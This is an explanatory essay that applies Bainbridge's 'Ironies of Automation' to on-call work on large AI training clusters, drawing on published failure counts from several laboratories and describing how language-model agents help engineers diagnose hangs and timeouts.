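# Ironies of automation applied to operating AI training clusters

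## Running a training cluster and the ironies of automation

"Ironies of Automation", a short 1983 paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, describes problems that arise when machines take over most of an operator's work and leave the rest to a person. The machine handles ordinary conditions, and the person steps in when something goes wrong. Because this seldom happens, the person comes to the hardest part of the job with little recent practice in any of it. Bainbridge wrote about process plants and aircraft cockpits, but AI laboratories now have a similar arrangement on the clusters where they train large models. Software restarts many failed jobs with nobody present, language-model agents have begun to search for the causes of failures, and engineers deal with what remains. Whether this partial automation would weaken engineers' skill at diagnosis, and leave laboratories more fragile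 when a new kind of failure arrives, depends a good deal on what the work is like.

### One job on thousands of chips

Training a large language model means adjusting billions of numbers, called parameters, over many thousands of small steps. In each step, the computers run a batch of text through the model, calculate which way each parameter should move to reduce the error (the gradient), and move it. Accelerators, which are chips such as GPUs, do the arithmetic, and a large model does not fit on one of them. In *Operating Multi-Node Full Fine-Tuning on NVIDIA B300*, a field report from engineers at Samsung SDS, Kim, Jeon and colleagues (2026) calculate the memory needed to train a modest model of 32.76 billion parameters. Each parameter takes about 16 bytes during training: 2 for the parameter itself, 2 for its gradient, and 12 for the records kept by the optimizer, the rule that turns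 gradients into updates. The total is 525 gigabytes, and each of their chips holds 275, so the team divided the model over 16 chips.

Large laboratories train on far more GPUs. Wang (2026), in *SCOUT*, a preprint on locating failures, cites one run on 12,288 GPUs and another, for Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, on 32,000. Si, Balaji and colleagues (2025), in *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs*, describe software that Meta built to let more than 100,000 GPUs train one model synchronously.

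Each accelerator usually has its own process, called a rank. Ranks exchange results many times per step through collectives, which are operations that every rank in the group has to join. One collective, all-reduce, adds up the ranks' versions of a set of numbers and returns the total to every rank. *Flight Recorder*, a 2026 post from the developers of PyTorch, a widely used training framework, explains that all the ranks in a group must run matching collectives in exactly the same order. If one rank doesn't join, the others wait, and the underlying communication library has no time limit of its own.

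One bad chip, cable or process can stop the whole job. In *Pre-Training LLMs on a Supercomputer*, a set of teaching slides from Argonne National Laboratory, Foreman (2026) estimates a job's mean time between failures as roughly that of one node (a server holding several accelerators) divided by the number of nodes. If each node failed once a year, a job using 16,000 nodes would stop about 44 times a day. Foreman describes a training run as something "you babysit for weeks".

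Checkpoints limit the work lost to a failure. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the training state: the parameters, the optimizer's records (about twice the size of the model), and bookkeeping such as the step number and the position in the data. After a failure, all ranks reload the last checkpoint and repeat the work done since. For a 20-billion-parameter model at Argonne, each checkpoint was 232 gigabytes, a simple save stalled training for about 24 seconds, and reloading took about a minute.

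How often to save is a small optimisation problem. Let *c* be the time a save takes, *T* the mean time between failures, and *τ* the interval between saves. Saving takes a fraction *c*/*τ* of the time. A failure lands on average halfway through an interval, so it loses *τ*/2 of work, or a fraction *τ*/(2*T*) of the time. The total loss is smallest when *τ* = √(2*cT*), where the two losses are equal. With a 24-second save and a failure every three hours, *τ* is 720 seconds, or twelve minutes, near the low end of Foreman's estimate of "tens of minutes".

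The formula leaves out the time between the stop and the restart, which no choice of interval shortens. That time goes partly to finding out what broke and partly to mechanical steps such as setting up communication between ranks. At 96,000 GPUs, Si and colleagues needed more than four minutes for that setup with NVIDIA's standard library, and their own version cut the time by a factor of up to eleven.

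### Crashes, hangs, slowdowns and silent corruption

Wang separates detection, which is deciding that a job is unhealthy, from localization, which is identifying the component to act on. When a job crashes, both usually happen together. A process runs out of memory, the code throws an error, or a chip reports a fault, and the launcher or monitoring software identifies the process or machine. Operators usually know to restart or replace it.

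The other main kinds of failure, hangs and slowdowns, provide no such name. In a hang, every rank stops without reporting an error. In a slowdown, one slow rank (a straggler) holds all the others to its pace, so every rank looks about equally slow. Comparing raw times rank by rank is not enough to identify the straggler, since some ranks may have been given more work for good reasons.

Silent data corruption, where a chip returns a wrong number without raising an error, is worse. All-reduce adds that number into a total and sends it to every rank, and the optimizer uses that total to update the model. By then, the total doesn't show which chip was at fault, and the next checkpoint can be intact byte for byte and still contain corrupted parameters. An engineer has to find both the faulty chip and the last checkpoint saved before the corruption began.

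These categories describe symptoms. Wang points out that the same fault can show up as a crash if something reports it and as a hang if nothing does.

The Samsung team's run hung after going well for about five hours. At step 3,850 of 3,857, as the job moved towards its final checkpoint, all sixteen chips stalled for three hours until a watchdog timer fired. The system log showed no errors. The standard utilization gauge read 100 percent throughout, because it records only that a program is scheduled on the chip.

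The cause was the way the data had been prepared. The software gave each rank the same number of training records, but records differ in length, so some ranks got slightly more text than others. Rank 3 had 30,835 blocks of text and rank 11 had 30,888. Rank 3 ran out first, left the training loop, and joined the collective that guards the checkpoint. The other fifteen ranks were still in a different collective, combining gradients, so each side waited for the other. The difference was 0.17 percent of one rank's work, and the usual short test run could not have exposed the problem because it ends before any rank runs out of data.

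In such a case, the engineer sees a timeout from the communication layer, which is a poor guide to the cause. PyTorch's developers call it a "catch-all" error because anything that keeps a rank from a collective can trigger it, and the rank that reports it first is rarely the one at fault. *Time, Causality, and Observability Failures in Distributed AI Inference Systems* (2026) describes how one stalled GPU blocks its neighbours, which block theirs, until a GPU several hops away reports the problem. In Meta's fleet, more than 60 percent of these timeouts came from the CPUs that schedule the work, and 20 to 30 percent from the network or hardware. Three of the four training systems behind those figures train recommendation models, so the shares for language models may differ. Lengthening the timeout seldom helps, because in almost all the cases the ranks had fallen out of step and would never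 have caught up.

### What the on-call engineer does

The on-call engineer is the person whose turn it is to respond when a system fails. Companies that run large computing services often call the profession site reliability engineering, or SRE. The work is to notice a failure, diagnose it, mitigate it (get the service running again) and prevent the next one, and the Samsung hang needed all four.

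The team took three hours to notice the hang, and that delay caused most of the damage. They now monitor power draw, because a chip doing useful work drew 940 to 1,040 watts and a hung chip drew about 190, whatever the utilization gauge read. A normal checkpoint also drops power to about 190 watts, but then only rank 0 shows zero utilization, and it recovers within two minutes. In the hang, one rank stayed at zero and the rest at 100 percent, with no recovery. That pattern pointed to a deadlock within seconds, and the flight recorder, a log each rank keeps of the collectives it has launched, confirmed which rank had diverged. So that runs could finish, the team made every rank stop at the smallest block count, which discards about 0.085 percent of the text. To guard against another hang, they added a 2.7-second check before launch and a separate program that watches for the power signature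 of a hang.

Diagnosis can take far longer than that. The PyTorch developers write that without the flight recorder's logs, it can take hours and often involves rerunning the job with extra debugging settings. Speakers at the engineering conference @Scale (2026) described the work as lining up evidence across ranks, putting logs into a common format, reading unfamiliar code, and tracing back to the earliest point where the ranks diverged. They want an AI agent to do these tasks with some direction from a person.

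Automation can also mitigate a failure without diagnosing it. One Friday evening in May 2026, with nobody at work, a job at Argonne stopped producing output after step 37. After thirty minutes, a program killed the job, found no error message, replaced the machine hosting rank 0 more or less blindly, and relaunched the job. The second attempt ran until its allotted time ended.

Foreman distinguishes transient failures, which a retry clears, from systemic ones, which a retry reproduces. The Samsung hang was systemic. The team saved a checkpoint every 500 steps, so each automatic restart would have gone back to step 3,500, run for about half an hour, and presumably hung in the same place. Somebody had to work out that the data were uneven, and this is the part of the job that Bainbridge's argument applies to.

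### Bainbridge's argument

After the serious accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, investigators named operator error among the causes, and some people called for removing human operators from such systems altogether. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) argued that this would often worsen the problem it was meant to solve.

Bainbridge begins with the designer, who regards the operator as unreliable and tries to design him out. But designers make mistakes too, and their mistakes become a major source of trouble in operation. The designer also still leaves the operator "the tasks which the designer cannot think how to automate". These tasks are an arbitrary collection, and often nobody has thought much about how to support the person doing them.

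Training clusters show how automation leaves some tasks to people. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) presents a tool that finds the ranks holding up a stalled job by mapping which ranks are waiting for which. It takes under five seconds, even with more than 32,000 GPUs. Its developers checked it by injecting about 1,500 failures into test jobs. This is a sensible test, but it covers only the failures somebody thought to inject, and engineers have to deal with the rest.

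Bainbridge writes that operators in an automated plant have two duties, to monitor the automation and to take over (or call someone more experienced) when it fails. Taking over requires two kinds of skill, the first of which is manual. An experienced operator changes a process with a few well-timed adjustments, while an inexperienced one overshoots and the output swings around its target. Manual skill fades without use, so an operator who has spent years monitoring may have become inexperienced again. Something is usually wrong when operators have to take over, so they then need to be more skilled and less busy than average.

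Little of this manual side carries over to clusters. Engineers don't steer training runs by hand, and precise timing hardly matters when they type a command to remove a faulty machine. The cognitive side carries over much better. Bainbridge divides it into long-term knowledge and an understanding of the system's current state.

Operators use their long-term knowledge of how the process can behave to invent strategies for unfamiliar situations. Bainbridge argues that people retrieve knowledge well only if they use it often, and gives the example of a subject studied for a school exam and never used since. She also argues that people develop this kind of knowledge only by using it and getting feedback on whether it worked, so classroom teaching without practice does not stick. The people monitoring the first automated plants had previously run them by hand, and the plants were "riding on their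 skills". Bainbridge worries that later generations will not have those skills.

The pattern in the Samsung power readings is a fair example of this sort of knowledge, since the team worked it out from stalls it had run into. The engineers published the pattern as a table and built it into a program, so the next person on duty can benefit from it without having learned it. But that person will also have had one fewer occasion to learn why a chip at full utilization might be doing nothing.

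Bainbridge calls an operator's picture of the present "working storage". It consists mostly of the results of earlier predictions and decisions, along with what the operator means to do next. Raw readings are only a small part of it. The picture takes time to build, so operators of manual plants used to arrive fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who suddenly takes over from an automatic system has no such picture, and if they have to act fast, they act on very little information.

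Studies of vigilance had shown that even a highly motivated person cannot monitor effectively for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens on the display. Automatic alarms are therefore needed, and Bainbridge asks who will notice when they fail.

A company installs an automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, and then asks the operator to check that it is doing the job properly. Bainbridge calls this checking "an impossible task". The operator cannot follow the system's calculations as they happen, and can at best judge whether its decisions look acceptable. If human judgement was too weak for the task in the first place, it is not obvious why it should now override the system's decisions.

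Watchdog timers solved the first half of this problem on clusters long ago by taking over the constant monitoring. AI agents bring back the second half, because an engineer who reads an agent's account of why a run failed has to decide whether to believe it, often without having looked at the evidence.

Bainbridge also describes such a job as very boring and very responsible, with no chance to gain or keep the abilities that the responsibility requires. She knew of one plant where managers had to be present at night because otherwise the operators switched the process to manual.

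Bainbridge makes a qualification that matters a great deal for clusters. If alarms come often throughout the day, operators get plenty of experience controlling the process and thinking about it as part of their normal work. They get too little of this practice when the system rarely needs them. She therefore concludes that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in operator training, which she calls perhaps the final irony. For the same reason, her remedies include regular periods of hands-on control and practice on simulators.

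"Ironies of Automation" is a few pages of argument with citations. It provides little evidence, and Bainbridge does not claim otherwise. The studies of manual skill she cites compare experienced operators with inexperienced ones, and she reports no measurements of the same operators before and after automation. She writes only that there is "some concern" about later generations of operators. Her claims are best read as well-reasoned hypotheses.

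### How the argument has fared

Strauch's 2017 review, *Ironies of Automation*, reuses Bainbridge's title and adds that the ironies remain unresolved. Strauch counted 1,800 works citing her paper by November 2016, about three times as many as cited an earlier, similar paper on cockpit automation. He had worked at the US National Transportation Safety Board, and he matches her points to accidents. The closest to cluster work is the 2010 rupture of an oil pipeline near Marshall, Michigan. Alarms reached the control room in Edmonton almost at once, but for more than 17 hours the operators thought they were caused by a gap in the flow of oil inside the pipe. They twice ran the pumps to close the gap, which pushed more oil out through the rupture. They called in supervisors, who accepted the wrong diagnosis.

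The case shows how much harm a confident misdiagnosis can do, and that a senior title doesn't guarantee a correct diagnosis. It does not show that automation had reduced anyone's skill, since nobody knows how the same people would have done in a less automated control room. Strauch picked his accidents because they fit the argument, and he has no comparable count of the accidents that automation prevented.

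Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, apply Bainbridge's method to her own field. They argue that human factors, the study of how people and machines work together, has treated people as unreliable machine parts and their variability as a defect to train or design away. In their view, systems mostly work because people adapt, filling the gap between work as designers imagine it and work as it is done. They also identify an assumption that Bainbridge did not address explicitly, that a machine can replace a person without changing anything else. On a cluster, an agent that takes over the first look at every failure also changes what the engineers see and who talks to whom about it.

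*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) extends Bainbridge's argument to AI agents, stating as a general rule that the more an automated system can do, the more the operator's skills and awareness degrade. Bainbridge was more careful. She wrote that a formerly experienced operator "may now be an inexperienced one", and she tied the danger to how seldom people step in. The 2026 paper adds that people who rely on agents from the start may never build the basic skills, which applies her point about later generations to AI agents.

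### The argument as a chain

Applied to training clusters, the argument has six links:

1. Automation takes over the routine failures, so the failures that still reach engineers are fewer and harder.
2. Experienced engineers diagnose less often and lose some of their skill.
3. Engineers who join later never acquire the skill, because people used to learn it on routine failures.
4. When the automation gives up or gets it wrong, the engineer who takes over has no picture of the current state, and is slower or makes more mistakes than someone who had worked on the incident from the start.
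5. The added delay and error cost the laboratory more than automation saves on routine failures.
6. The laboratory does not make up for the lost practice in some other way, such as drills.

The argument does not need every step in the chain. Engineers could lose their skills or never develop them, and either would be enough. Skills could fade within months, whereas a failure to develop them would show only once the people who learned the old way have moved on. Even an engineer whose skills are intact could take over poorly, because the problem comes from joining the incident late. A laboratory could also become worse at novel incidents and still come out ahead if it saves enough on routine failures, so the argument must show separately that the laboratory is worse off overall.

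Most of the evidence for the middle links comes from pilots, doctors and plant operators, whose work is harder than an on-call engineer's in some ways and easier in others. An aircraft keeps flying while the pilot thinks, whereas a stalled training run stands still and wastes money. But a pilot's instruments show the aircraft directly, while an engineer starts from a timeout that probably names the wrong rank. Clusters supply their own evidence for the first link, which is worth checking first because of Bainbridge's qualification about frequent alarms. Engineers who still handle several hard failures a week are getting the practice that her operators lacked.

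## Which failures software already handles and which reach engineers

The argument starts from the premise that automation handles routine failures and leaves engineers with fewer, harder ones. Restart software was already doing this on training clusters before anyone used a language model to respond to failures, and several companies have published counts of the failures it handled.

### Counts from published runs

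*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes 54 days of training Meta's largest Llama 3 model on about 16,000 GPUs. The run stopped 466 times. Meta had planned 47 of those stops, for things like firmware upgrades, and 419 were unexpected, about one every three hours. Hardware was the confirmed or suspected cause of 78 percent of the unexpected stops. The run needed "significant manual intervention" only three times, and automation handled the rest.

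That is 0.7 percent, but it measures whether software or engineers got the job running again. Software bugs caused 54 of the interruptions, and restarting a job doesn't fix a bug, so somebody presumably looked for the cause while the run continued. Meta also doesn't say how much intervention counts as significant.

Meta's engineers later gave a fuller breakdown for a job on about 32,000 GPUs, in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*. Their table adds up to 678 unexpected interruptions. Automation found and removed servers with failing storage drives, and it handled locked-up operating systems well. It did worse with numerical faults, meaning silent data corruption and NaNs ("not a number", the value a chip returns for an undefined calculation such as zero divided by zero). These caused 37 interruptions, or 5.5 percent, and often needed an engineer. The engineers traced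 all 37 to seven servers, and each investigation took several hours to several days.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, describes a pretraining run that lasted 21.9 days on 6,144 GPUs and recovered from 103 interruptions, with a median of 9.7 minutes to the first resumed step. Reflection also sorted 99 failures from a later reinforcement learning stage, on about 10,500 GPUs, by how they ended. Software resolved 89 and people resolved two. In seven others something interrupted the automatic recovery, and the record doesn't show who fixed the last one. People therefore dealt with between 2 and 10 percent of the failures, depending on how those eight are counted.

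Reflection kept two people on call at a time, in 24-hour shifts. The alerting system notified them of a failure only if the software had not recovered the job within an expected period. It also notified them of sudden jumps in the training error. An on-call engineer could therefore first learn of most of the 103 recoveries from the shared logbook.

ByteDance has gone further in removing people from recovery. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) covers failures in 19 jobs, each on at least 9,600 GPUs. Removing a machine that had failed a health check resolved 32.5 percent of the failures, retrying on the same machines resolved 22.7 percent, and undoing a recent code change resolved 9.2 percent. Only 1.2 percent needed a more elaborate test for faults of unknown origin. Other methods, or people, resolved the remaining third. The share that a plain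 restart clears also varies widely between clusters. *Leto* (2026), a paper on restarting jobs without replacing hardware, compares ByteDance's 22.7 percent with a study on 256 GPUs in which restarting the training processes cleared 73 percent.

ByteDance's software is designed to isolate a fault quickly, even before anyone knows the exact cause. In one case, a job hung while it was evaluating the model. The software compared what each process was doing, found that the processes behaving differently belonged to a group of six machines, removed all six, and restarted training on standby machines. While training continued, engineers ran stress tests for several days and found that two of the six had defective cores.

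Teams with less automation handle routine failures themselves. The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) says that somebody had to resubmit the job by hand after every interruption. *LLM360 K2* (2025) describes training on 480 GPUs with hardware trouble almost every week. Each time, the team swapped the broken server for one from a pool of four spares and relaunched the job. Engineers on teams like these still get the routine practice that Bainbridge worried operators would lose.

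### Retrying against a person pressing start

*From Detection to Recovery* (2026), by the software company Lablup, compares automatic and manual recovery in 73 days of logs from a 504-GPU cluster that was training a 102-billion-parameter model. After a failure, the software waited about ten minutes and tried to restart training. Four of the 12 retry sequences got training going again, three of them on the first retry. Of the 104 sessions that people started by hand, 13 reached training. Lablup therefore reports a success rate of 33 percent for automatic retry and 12.5 percent for people.

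Lablup acknowledges that the comparison isn't like for like, because a sequence contains many attempts and a manual session is one attempt. The 12 sequences contained 61 retries. If each successful sequence stopped at its first success, 4 of the 61 retries worked, or about 7 percent. One sequence failed 30 times in a row, and without it the rate is 4 in 31, or 13 percent. On these numbers, software that retries blindly does about as well per attempt as a person, and it can retry at any hour.

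Downtime partly reflects whether engineers are available. In the 21 recoveries Lablup examined, median downtime was 1.9 hours for the four automatic ones and 3.3 hours for the 17 manual ones. Downtime for the manual ones ranged from almost nothing to 53 hours, because some failures came at night or on a weekend. Four automatic recoveries are too few to make much of the difference in medians.

People handled 17 of the 21 recoveries here, a far larger share than at Meta or Reflection. The eight sequences that failed were mostly software or network faults that a restart could not fix. Retrying cleared the transient failures and engineers handled the rest, which is close to the division of labour in the first link.

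### Tracing a fault that raises no error

OpenAI's GPT-4.5 training run had a fault that restarting couldn't fix. ZenML's *Training and Deploying GPT-4.5* describes a bug in PyTorch's summation function that showed up rarely but throughout the run. Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5* adds that the bug was in a fallback, the version of a routine that a library uses when the fast version doesn't apply. The bug produced wrong results without raising an error, and finding it took a lot of debugging. Both sources are brief secondhand accounts of a discussion among OpenAI staff.

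A rare fault in addition is awkward because almost everything in training involves addition. A test that calls the function a few thousand times may never reach the fallback. When a wrong number appears, it could just as easily come from bad data, a failing chip or a mistake in the model code, and rerunning the step on a different batch may make it disappear.

Meta's engineers published the steps of one such search, for a hardware fault on the 32,000-GPU job. They noticed this kind of corruption when the model's evaluation results looked wrong. Among the model's roughly two trillion parameters, they found 32 consecutive ones that had suddenly jumped by more than ten million. All 32 were in a single expert in one layer. An expert is one of several parallel sub-networks, and the model uses only a few of them for each piece of text.

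The engineers had traced the problem to one part of the model, so they checked which server ran that part. Diagnostic tools then confirmed that the machine was faulty.

They then built a tool for finding such machines. It runs a short training job on one server, using the same data every time and turning off every optimisation that could make results vary between runs. Healthy servers should produce identical checkpoints, so a server whose checkpoint differs is suspect. Other engineers can run the tool without knowing how to trace a parameter back to a server.

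### Harder, or only rarer

When software handles the easy failures, the average failure that reaches engineers is harder, even if no single failure has become harder. Suppose a cluster has 100 failures a month, of which 90 take an engineer five minutes each and 10 take five hours each. The average is about 35 minutes. Once software handles the 90, the average rises to five hours, but engineers still have the same 10 hard cases. They also lose 90 brief looks at a malfunctioning cluster each month, which may matter more to people who are still learning.

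Restart software alone doesn't make hard cases rarer; that would take something that solves them. The first link in the argument is that the remaining failures are "fewer and harder", and each part of that claim needs its own evidence.

Some failures that reach engineers are hard for anyone to diagnose. In one month of incidents on jobs of more than 2,000 GPUs, Wan and colleagues traced 21 of 26 hangs and 21 of 62 illegal memory accesses to the infrastructure, and the rest to users' code. An engineer therefore can't tell from the symptom alone which team to call. One chip malfunctioned only some of the time and only with certain number formats, and finding it took more than eight hours of stress testing. NVIDIA's diagnostic tool catches only about 70 percent of such chips at ByteDance.

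Resolution times differ in the same way. ByteDance's system took an average of 93 seconds to recover from a CUDA error (a failure in the software layer that runs programs on the GPU) and 4,289 seconds, or 71 minutes, to recover from a NaN.

Other failures that reach engineers are easy to fix once somebody looks. At Lablup's cluster, technicians replaced some hardware and nobody renewed the GPU licences, so the repaired servers could not rejoin. The software retried for hours, with too few servers to start the job. Reflection's pretraining run crashed because its login credentials expired partway through. Nobody had thought to write a rule for either problem. Bainbridge's remark that automation leaves people an arbitrary collection of tasks describes these cases better than any ranking by difficulty.

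How hard a failure is to diagnose also changes over time. At Reflection, a failed network card used to hang the job without an error because of a bug in NVIDIA's communication library. The next version fixed the bug, and the same hardware failure became an ordinary crash. ByteDance has automated part of the search for silent corruption. With 24 machines numbered 0 to 23, its software first splits them into six groups of four neighbours and has each group rerun a small version of the job. It then regroups the machines by the remainder when their number is divided by six and repeats the test. If the fault appears first in the group with machines 12 to 15 and then in the group with 1, 7, 13 and 19, the software can identify machine 13, the only one in both groups. Finding it might otherwise have taken an engineer a long day.

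As old failures become routine, new hard ones appear, mostly because laboratories keep changing the hardware, the software and the scale. On Lablup's cluster, saving and loading checkpoints was slow with 60 servers, a problem that had not appeared in tests with two to four. Five organisations had to pool their monitoring data to work on it, and the explanation was still uncertain. An early version of *From Detection to Recovery* attributes the delay to a limit of 128 simultaneous storage requests, but a revised version says only that requests were queuing and that the data cannot show why.

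*An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (Coles, Schuppli and colleagues, 2026) describes storage problems that were apparently solved while the team trained a 70-billion-parameter model on a Swiss supercomputer. The problems returned when the team trained an 8-billion-parameter model, because the smaller model got through its data faster and read more from storage, even on fewer servers. Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, said that the company could not have trained GPT-4.5 on exactly the systems it had used for GPT-4 (quoted in Lockwood, *GPT-4.5*).

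Automation may also make some of the failures left to engineers harder to diagnose. ByteDance saves time by holding non-urgent code changes until the next failure, when the job has to restart anyway. But if the restarted job fails again, an engineer may have to consider both the new code and a replacement machine as possible causes. Wan and colleagues note that this ambiguity makes faults harder to locate. Their software undoes the code change and checks whether the job survives.

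### How often an engineer gets a hard case

The Llama 3 numbers give a rough idea of how often an engineer practises manual intervention. Three significant interventions in 54 days is one every 18 days. Assuming 12 engineers share the duty equally and one handles each case, each engineer gets one about every 216 days. If an AI agent takes two of the three, the gap grows to about 648 days, or 21 months. Both gaps per engineer are proportional to the assumed number of engineers.

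In general, if *H* hard cases arise in *D* days, *N* engineers share the duty, and *k* of them work on each case, each engineer sees one about every *ND*/(*Hk*) days. The other records give quite different gaps for the same rota of 12, with one engineer per case:

| Source | GPUs | Days | Interruptions | Cases for people | Days between cases, per engineer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* | 16,000 | 54 | 419 | 3 | 216 |
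| *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* | 32,000 | about 74 | 678 | 7 | about 126 |
| *Beam Model Technical Report*, reinforcement learning | 10,500 | about 28 | 99 | 2 to 10 | 34 to 168 |
| *From Detection to Recovery* | 480 | 73 | 21 | 17 | about 52 |

The 74 days in the second row come from dividing 678 by the reported rate of 2.3 interruptions per thousand servers per day, assuming eight GPUs per server. The seven cases are the seven servers with numerical faults, and engineers may well have handled others. The companies also counted differently, so the last column gives little more than orders of magnitude.

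The real gaps are probably shorter. Engineers rarely work on a hard case alone. With two people on call together, as at Reflection, the Llama 3 figure would halve to 108 days, and an investigation that lasts several days probably involves more people. The counts also omit diagnosis done after the restart, such as the stress tests at ByteDance, even though it gives engineers practice too.

Laboratories also run many smaller jobs. *TrainMover* (2024) cites Meta's figure of 7.9 hours between failures for a 1,024-GPU job. Sixteen such jobs would use the same number of GPUs as Llama 3 and together stop about 49 times a day, compared with eight for the single large run. *GPUAlert* (Agarwal and Ekbal, 2026) puts the share of training jobs that fail on large clusters at roughly two in five. ByteDance logged 5,506 hangs across all its language-model training in three months, or about 60 a day, so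 an engineer there who wanted to study hangs would not have to wait long for one.

But engineers wouldn't learn much about diagnosing a large run from many of those failures. About a quarter of all incidents in the same ByteDance log were overloaded processors, exhausted memory or full disks. Small jobs also can't reproduce the faults that appear only at scale, like the storage queue at Lablup, and those faults are the most likely to be novel.

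Larger clusters should also give engineers more practice with hard failures. Meta's engineers estimate that a job on 100,000 GPUs has a failure every 18 minutes, or 80 a day. If 3 in 419 still needed a person, a hard case would come up every 1.7 days, and each of the 12 engineers would get one about every three weeks. That proportion could fall as the software improves or rise as the systems get more complicated.

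Engineers would also get practice at uneven intervals. On Beam's pretraining run, the share of time spent on useful training rose from 73 percent to 92 percent after Reflection relaunched the job with its accumulated fixes, so the last stretch would have been much quieter for whoever was on call. At ByteDance, problems increased late in the run, when engineers deployed a feature for training on long texts that caused several code failures. An average of one case every few months could therefore mean several cases in two weeks and then none for most of a year.

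Agents would change *H* more directly than any other quantity in the formula. If they resolve a share *a* of the hard cases without help, the gap between hard cases for each engineer grows by a factor of 1/(1 − *a*). The gap triples if agents resolve two-thirds of the cases. If they resolve nine-tenths, the Llama 3 figure becomes 2,160 days, or nearly six years, and a 12-person team as a whole would see one hard case every six months.

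## How AI agents diagnose cluster failures and where they go wrong

How many hard cases agents can take over from engineers depends on what they can do that the software already running on clusters can't. That software follows prewritten rules. For example, PyTorch includes a program that compares every rank's flight-recorder log and lists mismatches, such as a rank that never joined a collective. The program is fast and precise, but it can't explain the mismatches. To find the cause, someone has to read the model code, the training framework and perhaps the data loader.

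Agents help mainly because language models can read code they haven't seen before. An agent can also choose what to check next based on what it has just found, so engineers don't have to write a new rule for every new kind of failure. *Leveraging Agents to Debug NCCL Watchdog Timeouts* (Liu, Wu and Thakore, 2026) describes using fixed checks to show what differs between ranks and an agent to work out why. According to the paper, these timeouts take hours to days to diagnose without an agent, and sometimes weeks. A few engineers become the experts, and everyone else relearns the same procedure while on call.

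### From a timeout to a line of code

A workflow published in June 2026 starts after the watchdog timer has killed the job. The timer's message includes a collective operation and a time, but the trouble usually began earlier, so the agent must find when the ranks first diverged.

The agent first groups the ranks by their last recorded progress. Each rank keeps its own log, but the agent can compare the logs because collectives carry sequence numbers. In Liu and colleagues' example, most ranks are waiting at all-reduce number 812, a handful are still at 811, and one has stopped launching collectives.

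Next, the agent walks back through the sequence to the earliest mismatch. There are four usual kinds:

- A rank called a different collective from its peers, or called the same ones in a different order.
- The ranks called the same collective with incompatible data, such as arrays of different shapes.
- Some ranks never reached the collective, because they stalled or took another path through the code.
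- Some ranks are only late, because their CPUs are slow, and the delay looks like a communication failure.

Each kind requires searching a different part of the system. In the example, all ranks agree up to a certain training step. In the next step, the outlier rank never reaches the point where the ranks combine their gradients.

To link the mismatch to code, the agent then follows the call stack (the chain of functions a process was running) to the source files and looks for a condition that could come out differently on different ranks. Here, the odd rank had left the step early. An early-stopping rule that only one rank evaluates could cause that, as could an error handler that catches a problem on one rank and lets it continue alone. A useful diagnosis is specific enough to check, for example that this rank leaves the step when a certain condition holds, and that the condition depends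 on data only this rank sees.

Finally, the agent proposes a test to confirm its diagnosis, usually two or three small additions to the code at the suspected point. These might include a log line just before each collective that records the type and shape of the data, and an assertion that stops the program if the ranks have made different decisions. If the diagnosis is right, the intermittent hang becomes an immediate crash with a clear message.

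The engineer gives the agent some direction as it works, decides whether the diagnosis is right, and writes the fix. The fix here is a short change that makes the ranks decide together whether to stop, so that if one stops, they all do.

An agent following this workflow would probably have found the one rank that was out of step in the Samsung hang, and read in the code that a rank leaves the training loop when its data runs out. It is less clear whether the agent would then have counted the blocks of text on each rank, since the code looked correct and the unevenness was in the data.

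Liu and colleagues write that the approach has worked well for them, but they report no accuracy rate or time savings, and they describe their worked example as generic. The confirming test is the best safeguard in the design because it produces evidence that doesn't depend on the agent's explanation. It works less well for rare failures. If a job hangs once a week, three days without the assertion firing gives the engineer little information.

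### Reports from training clusters

Tencent, Microsoft and AMD have all written about agents on their training clusters. At Tencent and Microsoft, most of the measured gains came from software that doesn't use a language model.

*ARGUS* (Zhou, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes Tencent's system for finding slow components, which has run for more than six months on a cluster of over 10,000 GPUs. The system records what the CPU, the training framework and the GPU are doing in every training process, and slows training by less than 2 percent. Ranks with the same role should take about the same time to do the same work, so the software uses statistics alone to compare their timings and flag outliers. Engineers then inspect detailed traces of those few ranks.

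The Tencent team has also begun to give these results to language-model agents. They report, as "preliminary experience", that agents cut the average diagnosis time from tens of minutes to minutes. They don't say how many cases this covers or how often the agents were wrong. They did measure the overhead of the recording and how far they could compress the data.

Their five case studies show more about what is left for people. In three, the software found the slow machines, or the slow group of ranks, by itself. In another, a job on about 4,000 GPUs ran below its expected speed and no alarm fired. An engineer looking through a dashboard noticed that one rank took about 173 milliseconds to do a piece of work that its peers finished in 92. The software had missed it because the job trained on images of many shapes, so timings already varied by a factor of two or three. The step times of all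 the ranks also looked the same, as they do with any straggler.

In the remaining case, the software reported spikes in step time but couldn't identify their source. Engineers traced them to a library that compiles new code whenever an image has a new shape. The library kept the compiled code only in the running process's memory, so each automatic restart by the recovery software erased it and added to the slowdowns by forcing the job to compile everything again.

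People also got one of the five wrong. On a job of about 10,000 GPUs, the time per step rose from 30 seconds to more than 90. A separate monitoring system had reported a network port down on one of the affected machines, so the operators blamed the network and scheduled a repair. ARGUS had flagged eight ranks that were slow at pure computation, which doesn't use the network. Training recovered when the team replaced the machines. Agents' error rates should be compared with those of tired people looking at the same misleading alert, but none of these reports makes that comparison.

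Microsoft Research's *SIGMA* (2025) covers a cluster of about 2,000 accelerators of a new type, where many failures were not yet in any manual. Between March and July 2025, the average time to recover a job fell from 2.52 hours to 0.16 hours, or about ten minutes. The share of hardware failures resolved without a person rose from 43 percent to 98 percent. *SIGMA* describes recovery in March as entirely manual, which seems inconsistent with the 43 percent, but the improvement is large either way.

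The paper, whose subtitle refers to an "AI-empowered training stack", describes three cooperating agents: one proposes a cause, one writes code to test it against the measurements, and one judges whether the evidence is good enough. The team attributes the ten-minute recoveries to rule-based detection and recovery rather than to these agents. According to an appendix, the team had not yet deployed the agents on the live cluster, and engineers were using them offline.

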